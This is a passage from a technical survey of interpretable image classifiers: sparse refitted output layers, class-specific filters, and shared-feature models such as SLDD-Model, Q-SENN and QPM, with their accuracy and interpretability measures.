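The sparse layer's contributions explain the refitted model exactly, but the original network may reach its decisions differently. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that the two agree. With error rates of 26.0% and 27.8%, the models could disagree on only about 2% of images, or on more than half if they make their mistakes on different images.

The tests with the top ten features show that the refitted layer has few backup features, whereas the original layer has many. A removal test on the refitted layer can therefore make a feature look indispensable when it isn't in the original network.

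Some findings about the sparse layer hold for the original network too. Wong and colleagues also refitted the output layer of a toxic-comment classifier based on the language model BERT, and found that the sparse version treated words for identity groups as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse model's classification 74.4% of the time and the original's 62.2% of the time. With photographs, edits that reliably changed the sparse layer's prediction only sometimes changed the original dense layer's. A sparse layer is therefore a good source of hypotheses about the original network, but each one needs to be tested on that network.

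An alternative is to fit the new layer to the original network's predictions instead of the true labels. This should make the two models agree more closely, but close agreement does not guarantee similar accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear models to the outputs of networks that predict a number. Some matched the network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models, and several were less accurate than a linear model trained directly on the data.

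Anyone who uses a sparse layer to explain the original should therefore report both its accuracy and its agreement with the original. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) recommends measuring a substitute's errors across all of a model's outputs. For a refitted layer, this would mean comparing its logits with the original layer's for every class, after subtracting each image's mean logit.

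### Correlated features make the selection unstable

Suppose two standardised features always have the same value, and a class needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. Any division of that weight between them gives the same predictions, and the absolute-value penalty is 1 whether one feature gets all the weight or each gets half. The squared penalty is 0.5 if one feature gets all the weight and 0.25 if each gets half, so the elastic net penalty is lowest for an equal split. But when $\alpha$ is 0.99, the total penalties are 0.995 and 0.9925 times $\lambda$, a difference of only 0.25%. If the features are merely similar, a slight advantage for one of them on the training images can easily outweigh this difference.

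Zou and Hastie call the tendency to keep correlated features together the grouping effect. In a talk on the method, Zou contrasted this with the lasso, which tends to keep one variable from a group and drop the others. Wong and colleagues used such a small squared term that their fitted layers probably behave more like the lasso. A feature missing from a layer may therefore be a near-duplicate of one that the layer kept.

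One way to check the fit is to repeat it on random subsets of the images and count how often each feature is selected, but near-identical features distort these counts. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) calls this vote splitting. If two near-identical features are each selected in half the fits, both can rank below a weaker feature that has no duplicate. Counting how often at least one member of a correlated group is selected would avoid this.

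Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each individual model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order. The lasso is the extreme case in their analysis because it can give all the credit to one feature of a correlated pair. Averaging importance over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied.

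The set of features that a refitted layer uses for a class can change when the training images, the penalty or the underlying network changes. Rerunning the solver on the same features and images gives the same set, because the objective has a single solution.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, worked out which output layers are almost as good as the best one. Their networks compare parts of an image with learned examples, called prototypes, and combine the similarity scores in a linear layer. With everything else frozen, the loss near the best weights $w^*$ is roughly quadratic. The layers whose loss $\ell$ is at most $\theta$ therefore fill an ellipsoid:

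$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction. If two features are near-duplicates, moving weight from one to the other hardly raises the loss, so the ellipsoid is long in that direction.

In experiments on images of birds, cars and dogs with six networks, Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes and adjusted the remaining weights, with no loss of test accuracy. In one case, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. But some prototypes could not be replaced. In a classifier of skin lesions, their method indicated that one prototype should not be removed, and removing it along with nine others cut accuracy from 70.4% to 57.9%.

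These networks restrict each prototype to positive evidence for its own class, so the numbers may not apply to an ordinary ResNet. The same calculation could still be useful there, since it would separate the features that every accurate layer must use from those that only some accurate layers use.

### Five features per class

Thirty features are still a lot for a person to consider at once. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) used glm-saga to fit ResNet-50 output layers with an average of five features per class, as a baseline for its own method.

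| Dataset | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, five per class | Features used in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 58.0% | 1,627 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 86.6% | 78.0% | 809 |
| Stanford Cars | 92.1% | 86.8% | 807 |

The ImageNet layer loses 18 points and still uses about 80% of the network's features. Each class has a short explanation, but understanding the whole layer would require interpreting 1,627 features, each used for only about three classes.

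Norrenbrock and colleagues also checked whether similar birds had similar weights. They took the 25 pairs of species that people had described most alike and divided the similarity of the model's weights by the similarity of the descriptions. A perfect match would score 100%. The dense layer scored 34.0% and the sparse one 2.5%, so even species that look nearly identical had very different weights in the sparse layer. Leaving out the features two species share may help to tell them apart, but the resulting feature sets describe the birds poorly. Near-duplicate features could also lower the score if one duplicate is used for one species and another for its lookalike.

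Norrenbrock and colleagues attribute the poor selection to glm-saga's local, step-by-step optimisation. But the elastic-net objective is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. A likelier explanation is that the objective penalises the size of the weights, while the goal is to limit how many are nonzero. The penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps, so refitting them without the penalty might recover some accuracy.

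They also describe the features as uninterpretable, and refitting the output layer can't change that. If a feature responds to both fish and ambulances, the new layer can only use it or leave it out. Models whose features are also adapted to the sparse layer keep far more accuracy with five features per class.

### Refitting on named concepts

Later work often applies the same solver to named concepts instead of raw features. A concept bottleneck model inserts a layer of scores for concepts such as "yellow belly" before the output layer. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) derived 2,648 concepts from a ResNet-50's features and used a language model to name them. They then trained a layer to predict the concepts and fitted a sparse output layer with glm-saga, again with $\alpha$ at 0.99. With five concepts on average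 accounting for 95% of a class's score, the model reached 72.18% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.15% for the original network.

This measure of sparsity adds up the absolute contributions in each image and counts how many of the largest are needed to reach 95% of the total. De Santis and colleagues prefer it to counting nonzero weights because limiting that count can force a varied class to rely on too few concepts. ImageNet's pineapples, for instance, may be peeled or growing in a field, so the class needs concepts for both, even though each photograph uses only some of them. Because a class may have many more than five nonzero weights under this measure, the 72.18% isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% in the *QPM* experiment.

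Readable names don't guarantee that the model uses the concepts they refer to. On CUB-200-2011, De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words and repeated the rest of the procedure. When ten or more concepts accounted for a score, the random words gave about the same accuracy as the real concepts, which did better only in sparser layers.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how a refitted layer can succeed with meaningless inputs. Suppose the features vary in only $m$ directions, so that $f = Uz$ for some $m$ numbers $z$, and the "concepts" are $K$ random mixtures of them, $c = Pf$. If $K$ is at least $m$, a new layer can undo the mixing and reproduce the original logits exactly:

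$$W f = W\,U\,(PU)^{+}\,c$$

Here $W$ holds the original weights and $(PU)^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which recovers $z$ from the mixtures. Undoing the mixing generally takes many nonzero weights per class, which would explain why the random words lost their advantage in sparse layers. Accuracy is therefore better evidence in a sparse layer than in a dense one that individual inputs carry useful information about the classes. However, people still have to examine those inputs to find out what they detect.

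## Training filters to respond to a single class

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, trained each filter in the last convolutional layer to respond to one class or a few. This changes what the network's features respond to, which refitting the output layer can't do. Earlier methods assigned every class the same number of filters before training. Their method learns the assignment while training the network, so some classes can have more filters than others, and similar classes can share them.

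### The class-specific gate

The assignment is a matrix $G$ with one row per class, one column per filter and entries between 0 and 1. In some training epochs, the network uses a gated path, which multiplies each filter's output by that filter's entry in the row for the image's true label. Suppose three filters have activations of 2, 3 and 1 for a photograph of a hen, and the "hen" row of $G$ is 1, 0 and 0.5. The output layer receives 2, 0 and 0.5 in the gated path, and 2, 3 and 1 in the standard path, which omits the multiplication. Both paths use the same network weights.

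The loss has three terms:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat{y}^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G \rVert_1, g)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) for the standard path's prediction $\hat{y}$. The second is the same loss for the gated path's prediction $\hat{y}^{G}$, and it rewards the network for recognising a class from that class's filters alone. The third is a penalty that applies when the entries of $G$ add up to more than a limit $g$. Without it, every gate could stay fully open, making the two paths identical. The largest entry in each column of $G$ must also be 1, so every filter is fully open to at least one class.

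Gradients through the gated path are weak because it blocks most filters, so Liang and colleagues alternate between the paths instead of training both at once:

1. In a gated epoch, each step adjusts the network's weights and the gates to reduce the second and third terms. It then divides each column of $G$ by its largest entry and sets negative entries to zero.
2. In a standard epoch, each step adjusts only the network's weights, to reduce the first term.
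3. At test time, only the standard path runs.

On CIFAR-10, one epoch in three was gated.

The gated path can reveal the correct class to the output layer, as a keep-only test does when it uses the true label. In *PICNN*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that the gated loss in their two-path network quickly fell to zero when they used the true label, so they draw the label at random from the probabilities that the standard path predicts. In Liang and colleagues' method, the standard epochs probably limit this problem, because a hen filter that also responds to ducks would add false evidence for "hen" whenever the gates are absent.

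### Accuracy and class specificity

Liang and colleagues measured specificity with a mutual-information score. For each filter, they estimated how much its activation reveals about whether an image belongs to a given class, took the highest value over all classes, and averaged these values over the filters.

On CIFAR-10, the gate raised a ResNet-20's score from 0.112 to 0.160, while accuracy barely changed (91.7% without the gate and 91.9% with it). With ten equally common classes, the score can't exceed 0.325, so the average filter rose from about a third of the maximum to about half. The gates were as strict as they could be, with an average value of 0.1, which means each filter was open to almost exactly one of the ten classes. In the standard path, the filters were still much less specific than their gates.

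On ImageNet, a ResNet-18's score rose from 0.551 to 0.626 and its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%. These scores can't have been computed on the full dataset using the stated definition, because the maximum for 1,000 equally common classes is 0.008. They may come from a sample with a different mix of classes. The gate matrix shows how hard it is to give every ImageNet class its own filters. With 512 filters and an average entry of 0.0016, the entries add up to about 820, so well over 100 classes had no fully open filter.

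The third test used photographs of six kinds of animal from PASCAL VOC and a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. The gate raised the score again, and accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2%. That gain is 12 of the 1,700 test images, and the gated and ordinary networks had different layers frozen during training, so it is weak evidence that the gate improves accuracy.

Liang and colleagues then masked every filter in the CIFAR-10 network whose gate for "plane" was above 0.5, and the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary ResNet-20 still recognised planes after losing the 10% of its filters with the highest average activation for that class. The same thing happened when they masked the filters for two classes at once.

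This is good evidence that the gated network had few backup filters for a class. The comparison with the ordinary network is less convincing, because Muizz and colleagues' more thorough search did find the channels that an ordinary network needed to recognise a class.

### Two reimplementations and the missing label

Badola and colleagues reimplemented the gate and compared the two paths of each trained network.

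| Dataset | Network | Gated path | Standard path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 88.09% | 88.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 84.07% | 84.07% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 36.33% | 36.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 37.94% | 38.52% |

The accuracies are nearly equal, so the gates preserved the information the output layer uses. But both columns are for networks trained with gates, so the table doesn't show how much gating lowers accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-20 in Badola and colleagues' other experiments reached 91.17% accuracy, about three percentage points higher than the gated one.

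Because the gated path needs the image's label, Badola and colleagues conclude that the method can interpret a network on a labelled dataset but can't be used on new data. This is true of the gated path, but Liang and colleagues use that path only for training. The standard path makes the predictions, and the finished matrix still lists which filters belong to each class. The gates could even be used without a label, by multiplying each class's output weights by that class's own row:

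$$z_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, G_{cj}\, f_j + b_c$$

This is a sparse output layer much like Badola and colleagues'. Its accuracy could differ from the gated path's because training applies one row to all the logits.

A more serious problem is that the original results have been hard to reproduce. Guo and colleagues tested the gate on a ResNet-18 against ordinary training and their own method, which treats each entry of the matrix as the probability that a filter belongs to a class. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

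| Training | All filters | Only the class's filters | All other filters | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% | 0.191 |
| Class-specific gate | 83.0% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 0.132 |
| PICNN | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% | 0.243 |

Here the gate made the filters less class-specific than ordinary training did, and it lowered accuracy by 12 points. On two other datasets it lowered accuracy by less than a point, but its mutual-information score was again the lowest of the three. Guo and colleagues were testing a competing method and may not have tuned it carefully. Badola and colleagues also note that the published code left out the part that learns the gates, which makes the method hard to reproduce exactly.

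PICNN's results look better than they are. The comparison with the ordinary network is weak because that network's filters for the class were selected at random. PICNN also uses the network's first prediction to choose which filters to keep, so the 94.8% may partly reflect filters that reproduce that prediction regardless of the image. The 33.3% is stronger evidence, but on the six PASCAL VOC animals the network still classified 63.9% of images correctly without the class's filters, compared with 80.0% with all of them.

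Class-specific filters seem to reduce accuracy more as the number of classes grows. PICNN reduced it by 0.1 points with 10 classes, 3.1 with 100 and 6.4 with 200. This is probably because similar classes need similar features, so if no filter may serve two breeds of dog, the network has to learn fur and ears twice. Leavitt and Morcos saw a larger loss when they rewarded class selectivity throughout a ResNet-18. With a strong reward, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 51.6% to about 25%. Rewarding selectivity only in the last three layers had a similar effect.

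Ordinary networks appear to depend less on class-specific filters. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* found that disabling the most selective channels in a fully trained ResNet-50 lowered overall accuracy less than disabling random channels. A network trained to have class-specific filters may therefore work quite differently from the ordinary network it replaces.

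### Fixing the assignment in the architecture

Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, argue that learning the assignment makes the gate hard to train. Their Feature-Align CNN (FA-CNN) fixes the assignment in advance. With six maps per class, for example, the first six final feature maps belong to the first class and the next six to the second. A class's score is the average of its maps over all positions, with no learned weights. *Network In Network* had used the same idea in 2013 with one map per class. FA-CNN divides each score by the sum of the scores instead of applying softmax.

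Because each final map is assigned to one class, the maps also serve as class attribution maps. Grad-CAM weights each map by how much the class's score changes with it. In FA-CNN, that weight is the same positive number for all of a class's maps and zero for the others, so the Grad-CAM map for "stork" is the average of the stork maps. One pass through the network gives the maps for every class. The proof depends only on the final averaging step, so it would hold for any network that ends with that step.

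The rest of the design tries to keep each channel's meaning stable through the network. In an ordinary ResNet, a block can add such large values to its input that it swamps what was there. FA-CNN limits the change at layer $L$:

$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{L}\right) X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L} \tanh F(X_{L-1})\right)$$

Here $X_L$ is the layer's output and $F$ stands for its convolutions. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, multiplying both sides by $L$ shows that each layer changes the running total $L X_L$ by at most 1. In a 24-layer network, no layer can change a map by more than 1/24 of its largest possible final value.

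Researchers can therefore watch a class map develop across layers. In a photograph of a stork, the early stork maps responded to the grass. That response faded after layer 9, and from layer 12 onwards the maps largely agreed with Grad-CAM. But the limit doesn't guarantee that a channel keeps the same meaning across layers, because many small changes can add up to a completely different map.

Farvardin and Chapman trained FA-CNN with a minimal recipe that left out the usual momentum and weight decay. They trained the ResNets both with and without them. ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes.

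| Network | Recipe | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN | minimal | 93.13% | 77.03% | 81.78% |
| FA-CNN with a learned output layer | minimal | 93.80% | 75.32% | 77.50% |
| Same network, ordinary connections and output layer | minimal | 92.97% | 75.07% | 76.98% |
| ResNet-18 | minimal | 93.57% | 73.96% | 77.74% |
| ResNet-18 | standard | 94.89% | 77.31% | 83.44% |
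| ResNet-50 | standard | 94.49% | 78.10% | 82.96% |

FA-CNN was one to two points less accurate than the best ResNet on each dataset. With the same minimal training recipe, the fixed assignment did better than a learned output layer on the two datasets with 100 classes. The fixed assignment's effect on accuracy is uncertain because there are no results for FA-CNN with the standard recipe.

Scaling up is a bigger concern. The design uses the same number of channels in every layer, so six maps for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 6,000 channels in each one. A single 3 × 3 convolution of that width has 324 million weights, more than ten times as many as all of ResNet-50.

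FA-CNN also provides no direct evidence against a class. In a photograph of a shipping crate next to a trash can, methods that cover parts of the image found regions that counted against a class, while FA-CNN's maps could show only regions that supported one.

### Whether a class detector explains anything

If a network's plane filters simply detect planes, then saying it classified a photograph as a plane because those filters were active only restates the prediction. In FA-CNN, the contributions to "plane" are the plane score split into several parts. Explaining why the plane filters responded requires examining the earlier layers, where contributions no longer add up exactly.

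Norrenbrock and colleagues make this objection to *PIP-Net* (2023), a network that learns prototypes of object parts. PIP-Net scores a class by adding up the evidence from the relevant prototypes it finds in the image. They argue that many of PIP-Net's features have become class detectors, so that "classes are represented with themselves".

One measure of how class-specific a feature is is the share of its total activation that comes from the class that activates it most. In PIP-Net, this share averaged 24.4% for bird species and 37.1% for car models. In an ordinary ResNet-50, it averaged about 2% on both datasets. Some PIP-Net features got 99% of their activation from one class.

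About three-quarters of the typical bird feature's activation still came from other species, so the averages are less extreme than the objection suggests. PIP-Net used 731 features for 200 species, averaging 12 per species, so each feature served about three species. A feature can also be specific to a class without detecting the whole object. If only one species had a red eye, a red-eye detector would respond to that species alone, but we could still learn from it something about how the network recognises the species. PIP-Net's features may often detect parts in this way. On a measure of whether a class's top five features respond to different places in the image, PIP-Net scored 99.1% on birds and the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 57.7%.

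The gated networks look more vulnerable. In a variant with fixed gates, Liang and colleagues found that filters for the same class had similar weights, while filters for different classes had almost unrelated weights. The six filters assigned to the plane class may therefore be near-copies of one plane detector.

Classes are hard to compare when each has its own part detectors, even if the detectors are good. For the most similar pairs of birds, PIP-Net's weights captured 6.7% of the similarity that people described, compared with 34.0% for the ordinary dense layer. Norrenbrock and colleagues address this by making classes share a small number of features.

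### Uses for class-specific filters

A class detector can still show where an object is. For cats in PASCAL VOC, Liang and colleagues measured the overlap between a single filter's activation map and the animal's position, as the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered. The gate raised this overlap from 0.38 to 0.47. For class activation maps, which combine all the filters, it rose from 0.37 to 0.40. The gate also helped a separate classifier, trained on the network's features, detect images altered to fool the network. The classifier's error rate fell in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points.

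Class-specific filters also make it easier to edit one class without affecting others. In an ordinary network, where classes share filters, Chouman and colleagues found one filter with a selectivity of 0.92 for "dog" and 0.31 for "cat". Amplifying the filters associated with cats also amplified this one, so trying to turn a dog into a cat sometimes made the network more confident that it was a dog.

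Doctors could use the same kind of control to correct a diagnostic model. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) applied PIP-Net to bone fractures and skin cancer. The prototypes exposed problems in the data, such as text printed on X-rays, and people could then disable the unwanted prototypes directly.

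## Training a few features that classes share

A network with fewer features than classes can't give every class its own detector. If 200 bird species share 50 features and each species uses five, the average feature serves 20 species, so a species can be identified only by its combination of features. Fifty features allow 2,118,760 different sets of five, far more than 200 species need. Ideally, a feature that serves 20 species will learn to respond to something they have in common, such as a black neck. People could then describe a species by its five features and compare two species by the features they don't share.

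Researchers at Leibniz University Hannover have developed a series of models on this principle. For each model, they select 50 features from an ordinary trained network and assign about five to each class. They then train the network further to adapt the features to this fixed assignment. They based the choice of five on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can consider seven things at once, give or take two.

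### Adapting the features to a sparse layer

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, introduced the SLDD-Model (sparse low-dimensional decision model). They first train the full network with an extra term in the loss that rewards features for responding in different places. For an image with predicted class $c$, this feature diversity loss is

$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{x,y} \max_j \left( S_j(x,y)\, \frac{f_j}{\max_k f_k}\, \frac{|w_{cj}|}{\lVert w_c \rVert} \right)$$

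Here $S_j$ is the softmax of feature $j$'s map over its positions, so its values add up to 1. The two fractions shrink the map of any feature that is weakly active or has a small weight for the class. Only the largest value at each position counts, so two important features add less to the reward when they are in the same place than when they are in different places.

Next, a version of Wong and colleagues' elastic-net solver selects 50 features, adding them one at a time. A second fit on those 50 features gives each class an average of at most five nonzero weights. The output layer then stays fixed while the rest of the network trains further.

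This last step recovers most of the lost accuracy. On ImageNet, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with 50 features from 44.8% to 72.8%. With all 2,048 features available and each class still using about five, it raised accuracy from 62.2% to 76.7%, slightly above the original dense network's 76.1%. The extra training probably helps in its own right, so 76.7% is a fairer baseline than 76.1% for judging the effect of sharing. Against that baseline, limiting the network to 50 features lowers accuracy by about four points.

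### Making the weights equal

With real-valued weights, a shared feature can still become a class detector. Suppose a feature has a weight of 3 for "hummingbird" and 0.5 for 19 other species. Training can then separate hummingbirds from the other species by making the feature respond more strongly to hummingbirds. If all 20 weights are equal, a stronger response raises all 20 scores by the same amount, so only other features can separate the species.

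In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) therefore allow only three weight values: $-\alpha$, 0 and $\alpha$. They fit a sparse layer with very little penalty and keep the weights with the largest absolute values, an average of five per class. Each of these becomes $\alpha$ or $-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is their average absolute value, and the rest become zero. After fine-tuning, they fit the layer again to the changed features and repeat the cycle, so that an assignment based on a chance association can drop out.

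The Q-SENN paper compares the models on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB-200-2011 with artificial backgrounds. Each species always appears against the same kind of scene in training but against random scenes in the test. A dense ResNet-50 classified 39.4% of the test images correctly, the SLDD-Model 64.1% and Q-SENN 67.3%. Q-SENN reached 63.9% without the repeated cycle, and 70.0% with the cycle but real-valued weights. The repeated cycle therefore accounts for Q-SENN's gain over the SLDD-Model, while equal weights slightly reduced accuracy on this test.

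Equal weights made the decisions less dependent on single features. On the ordinary bird photographs, the largest contribution to the predicted class made up 46.8% of the total absolute contribution with real-valued weights and 30.0% with equal weights. For a class with five features, the lowest possible share is 20%.

The starting network also matters. PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50. With the older set, a sparse output layer reached 58% accuracy on ImageNet using 4.7 features per class. With the newer set, a sparse layer reached 66% using only 1.1 features per class, which means that many features already detected single classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore chose the older weights.

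### QPM's optimisation problem

The SLDD-Model and Q-SENN select the features first and the classes' sets afterwards, and their sets vary in size. QPM, which Norrenbrock and colleagues presented in 2025, makes both choices at once. Its name stands for Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model. The variable $s_j$ is 1 if the model keeps feature $j$, and $w_{cj}$ is 1 if class $c$ uses it. Both are otherwise 0. A solver looks for the values that maximise

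$$Z = \sum_{c,j} a_{cj}\, w_{cj}\, s_j \;-\; \sum_{j,k} r_{jk}\, s_j\, s_k \;+\; \sum_j b_j\, s_j$$

subject to three constraints:

$$\sum_j s_j = 50, \qquad \sum_j w_{cj}\,s_j = 5 \ \text{ for every } c, \qquad \sum_j w_{cj}\,w_{dj}\,s_j < 5 \ \text{ for all } c \neq d$$

The constraints fix the total number of features, give every class exactly five, and prevent two classes from having the same five.

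In the first term, $a_{cj}$ is the correlation between feature $j$'s activation and the label for class $c$ across the training images. This term does not use the original output weights, since the new layer replaces them. Maximising this term gives each class features that are more active for it than for other classes.

The second term penalises redundancy. Each feature has a list of its correlations with every class, and $r_{jk}$ is the cosine similarity between the lists for features $j$ and $k$. Negative similarities and those below a threshold count as zero. The threshold is set so that at least one selection of 50 features has no redundancy penalty.

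The last term favours features that respond in a small area. Before rescaling, $b_j$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\sum_{i} f_j(i)\, \max_{x,y} S_j(x,y;i)}{\sum_{i} f_j(i)}$$

where $i$ runs over the training images. The maximum is high when the feature's map has a sharp peak, and the weighting by $f_j$ makes this count most in images where the feature is active. Researchers can substitute other preferences here. On TravelingBirds, favouring features that respond away from the edges of the image raised QPM's accuracy from 64.7% to 68.9%.

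For a ResNet-50 and 200 bird species, the problem has 411,648 yes-or-no variables. Norrenbrock and colleagues use the commercial solver Gurobi. They first solve a looser problem that fixes only the total number of assignments, then add the other constraints for the classes that violate them. This usually takes less than four hours for birds or cars and about 11 hours for ImageNet. Three-day runs on the bird dataset raised the objective by 0.5% on average, but the models were 0.1 points less accurate, so finding the exact optimum seems to matter little.

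With the solution fixed, the logit is simply a sum of five features:

$$z_c = \sum_{j \in S_c} f_j$$

There is no bias, and each feature's contribution to its classes equals its activation, so ranking features by activation or by contribution gives the same order. The 0/1 weights also remove the ambiguity that comes from shifting a feature's weights for all classes together. However, QPM standardises its features, so a feature whose pattern is absent has a negative value and lowers the score of every class that uses it.

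### A four-feature example

Suppose a dataset contains hens, ducks and many other animals, and we solve the problem only for "hen" and "duck". We want to keep three of four features and assign two of those three to each class. All the numbers are invented.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to | comb, over a wide area | comb, in a small area | feathers | webbed feet |
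| Correlation with "hen" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Correlation with "duck" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Locality bonus | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Features 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 1, because both correlate only with "hen". The other similarities are at most 0.71, and the threshold sets them to zero. The sum in the penalty counts each pair twice, so keeping both comb features costs 2. There are four possible selections, shown here with a best assignment for each:

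| Features kept | Hen's set | Duck's set | Correlation | Penalty | Locality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1.3 | −2 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 1.6 | −2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Correlation alone would favour Features 1, 2 and 4, which would leave ducks with a comb feature. The redundancy penalty rules that out, and the locality bonus then tips the choice from Feature 1 to Feature 2. In the result, both birds use the feather feature, which cancels when we compare them:

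$$z_{\text{hen}} - z_{\text{duck}} = (f_2 + f_3) - (f_3 + f_4) = f_2 - f_4$$

### Accuracy

In Norrenbrock and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50 models, all three sparse models use 50 features in total.

| Model | Output weights | Features per class | CUB-200-2011 | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | real numbers | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| SLDD-Model | real numbers | 5 on average | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
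| Q-SENN | −α, 0, α | 5 on average | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 0, 1 | exactly 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

Simplifying the weights did not lower accuracy. On ImageNet, all three sparse models are far more accurate than a sparse layer on unchanged features, which reaches 58.0%, so most of the benefit comes from adapting the features. The differences among the three are much smaller. On the bird dataset, QPM is 0.6 points more accurate than the SLDD-Model, while repeated runs of either model typically vary by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

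Requiring exactly five features per class, rather than five on average, raised accuracy on birds from 84.3% to 85.1% but made little difference on cars. Adding the redundancy penalty to a version that already had the locality bonus raised accuracy on birds from 84.4% to 85.1%.

QPM has no negative weights. If every bird species in a dataset except one had a black beak, the shortest description of that species would be a negative weight on a black-beak feature. QPM would have to describe it some other way, or assign the black-beak feature to all the other species. Its results suggest that these three datasets don't require negative weights.

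Like a refitted output layer, QPM explains its own decisions rather than the original network's. The correlation between a QPM feature's activations before and after fine-tuning averaged 0.855, so the features are clearly related to the originals but no longer respond in quite the same way.

### What the interpretability measures leave out

Norrenbrock and colleagues score the models on four properties that they consider desirable in an explanation. These are the results for birds:

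| Model | Diversity | Class-independence | Contrastiveness | Structural grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 57.7% | 98.0% | 74.4% | 34.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 88.2% | 96.2% | 87.2% | 29.2% |
| Q-SENN | 93.3% | 95.5% | 93.0% | 23.4% |
| QPM | 90.1% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 47.9% |

Diversity measures whether a class's five most heavily weighted features respond in different places. The calculation divides each feature map by its mean absolute value, applies a softmax over the positions, and takes the largest of the five values at each position. The sum of these maxima, divided by five, is 20% if the maps are identical and approaches 100% if they peak in separate places. But two features that respond in different places may detect the same thing, such as the same speckled texture on the breast and the wing. A high score also doesn't mean a person could say what any of the features detects.

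Class-independence is the average share of a feature's activation that comes from outside its top class. A feature that responded at random to every image would score almost 100%. A perfect feature that was equally active for its 20 species and inactive for the rest would score 95%, since each species would account for a twentieth of its activation. QPM's 97.0% is higher, which suggests its features also respond to classes that don't use them.

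To calculate contrastiveness, Norrenbrock and colleagues fit two bell curves to each feature's activations across images and measure how little the curves overlap. Features that are clearly either on or off score high, and they are easier to describe, provided someone can work out what turns them on. A feature that switched on for both fish and ambulances could still score 100%. PIP-Net's class detectors scored 99.5% on birds.

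Structural grounding measures whether the species that people described most alike also have similar weights. QPM scores much better than the dense network, but the measure counts only how many features two species share, so a model could give two similar birds four shared features that have nothing to do with what people see in them. The measure also ignores dissimilar species, so it wouldn't penalise a model that gave a gull and a hummingbird nearly the same features.

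QPM did not have the highest score on this measure on ImageNet. It scored 34.5%, compared with 36.9% for the SLDD-Model and 17.9% for the dense network. Norrenbrock and colleagues had no human descriptions for ImageNet, so they used the similarity of class names according to CLIP. These names are a poor guide to how similar the classes are, since CLIP rated "hamster" and "snail" as more alike than "Rottweiler" and "Doberman".

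None of the four measures involves asking people to use an explanation. Wong and colleagues did test people's predictions for sparse layers, but they left the features unchanged. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge in their Q-SENN paper that only experiments with people can measure how interpretable people find such a model.

### Telling a Rottweiler from a Doberman

In a QPM trained on ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues found that "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" share four of their five features. The remaining feature of each breed responds to the dog's head. The shared features cancel, so the choice between the two breeds depends on only two numbers:

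$$z_{\text{Rottweiler}} - z_{\text{Doberman}} = f_{\text{Rottweiler head}} - f_{\text{Doberman head}}$$

An ordinary ResNet-50 would need 2,048 terms for the same comparison. The shorter comparison also makes it possible to predict when the model will fail. If the head is hidden, the model has no good evidence for either breed, so its classification depends on small differences between two nearly inactive features. In one test photograph, a Doberman's head isn't visible, and the model classified the dog as a Rottweiler.

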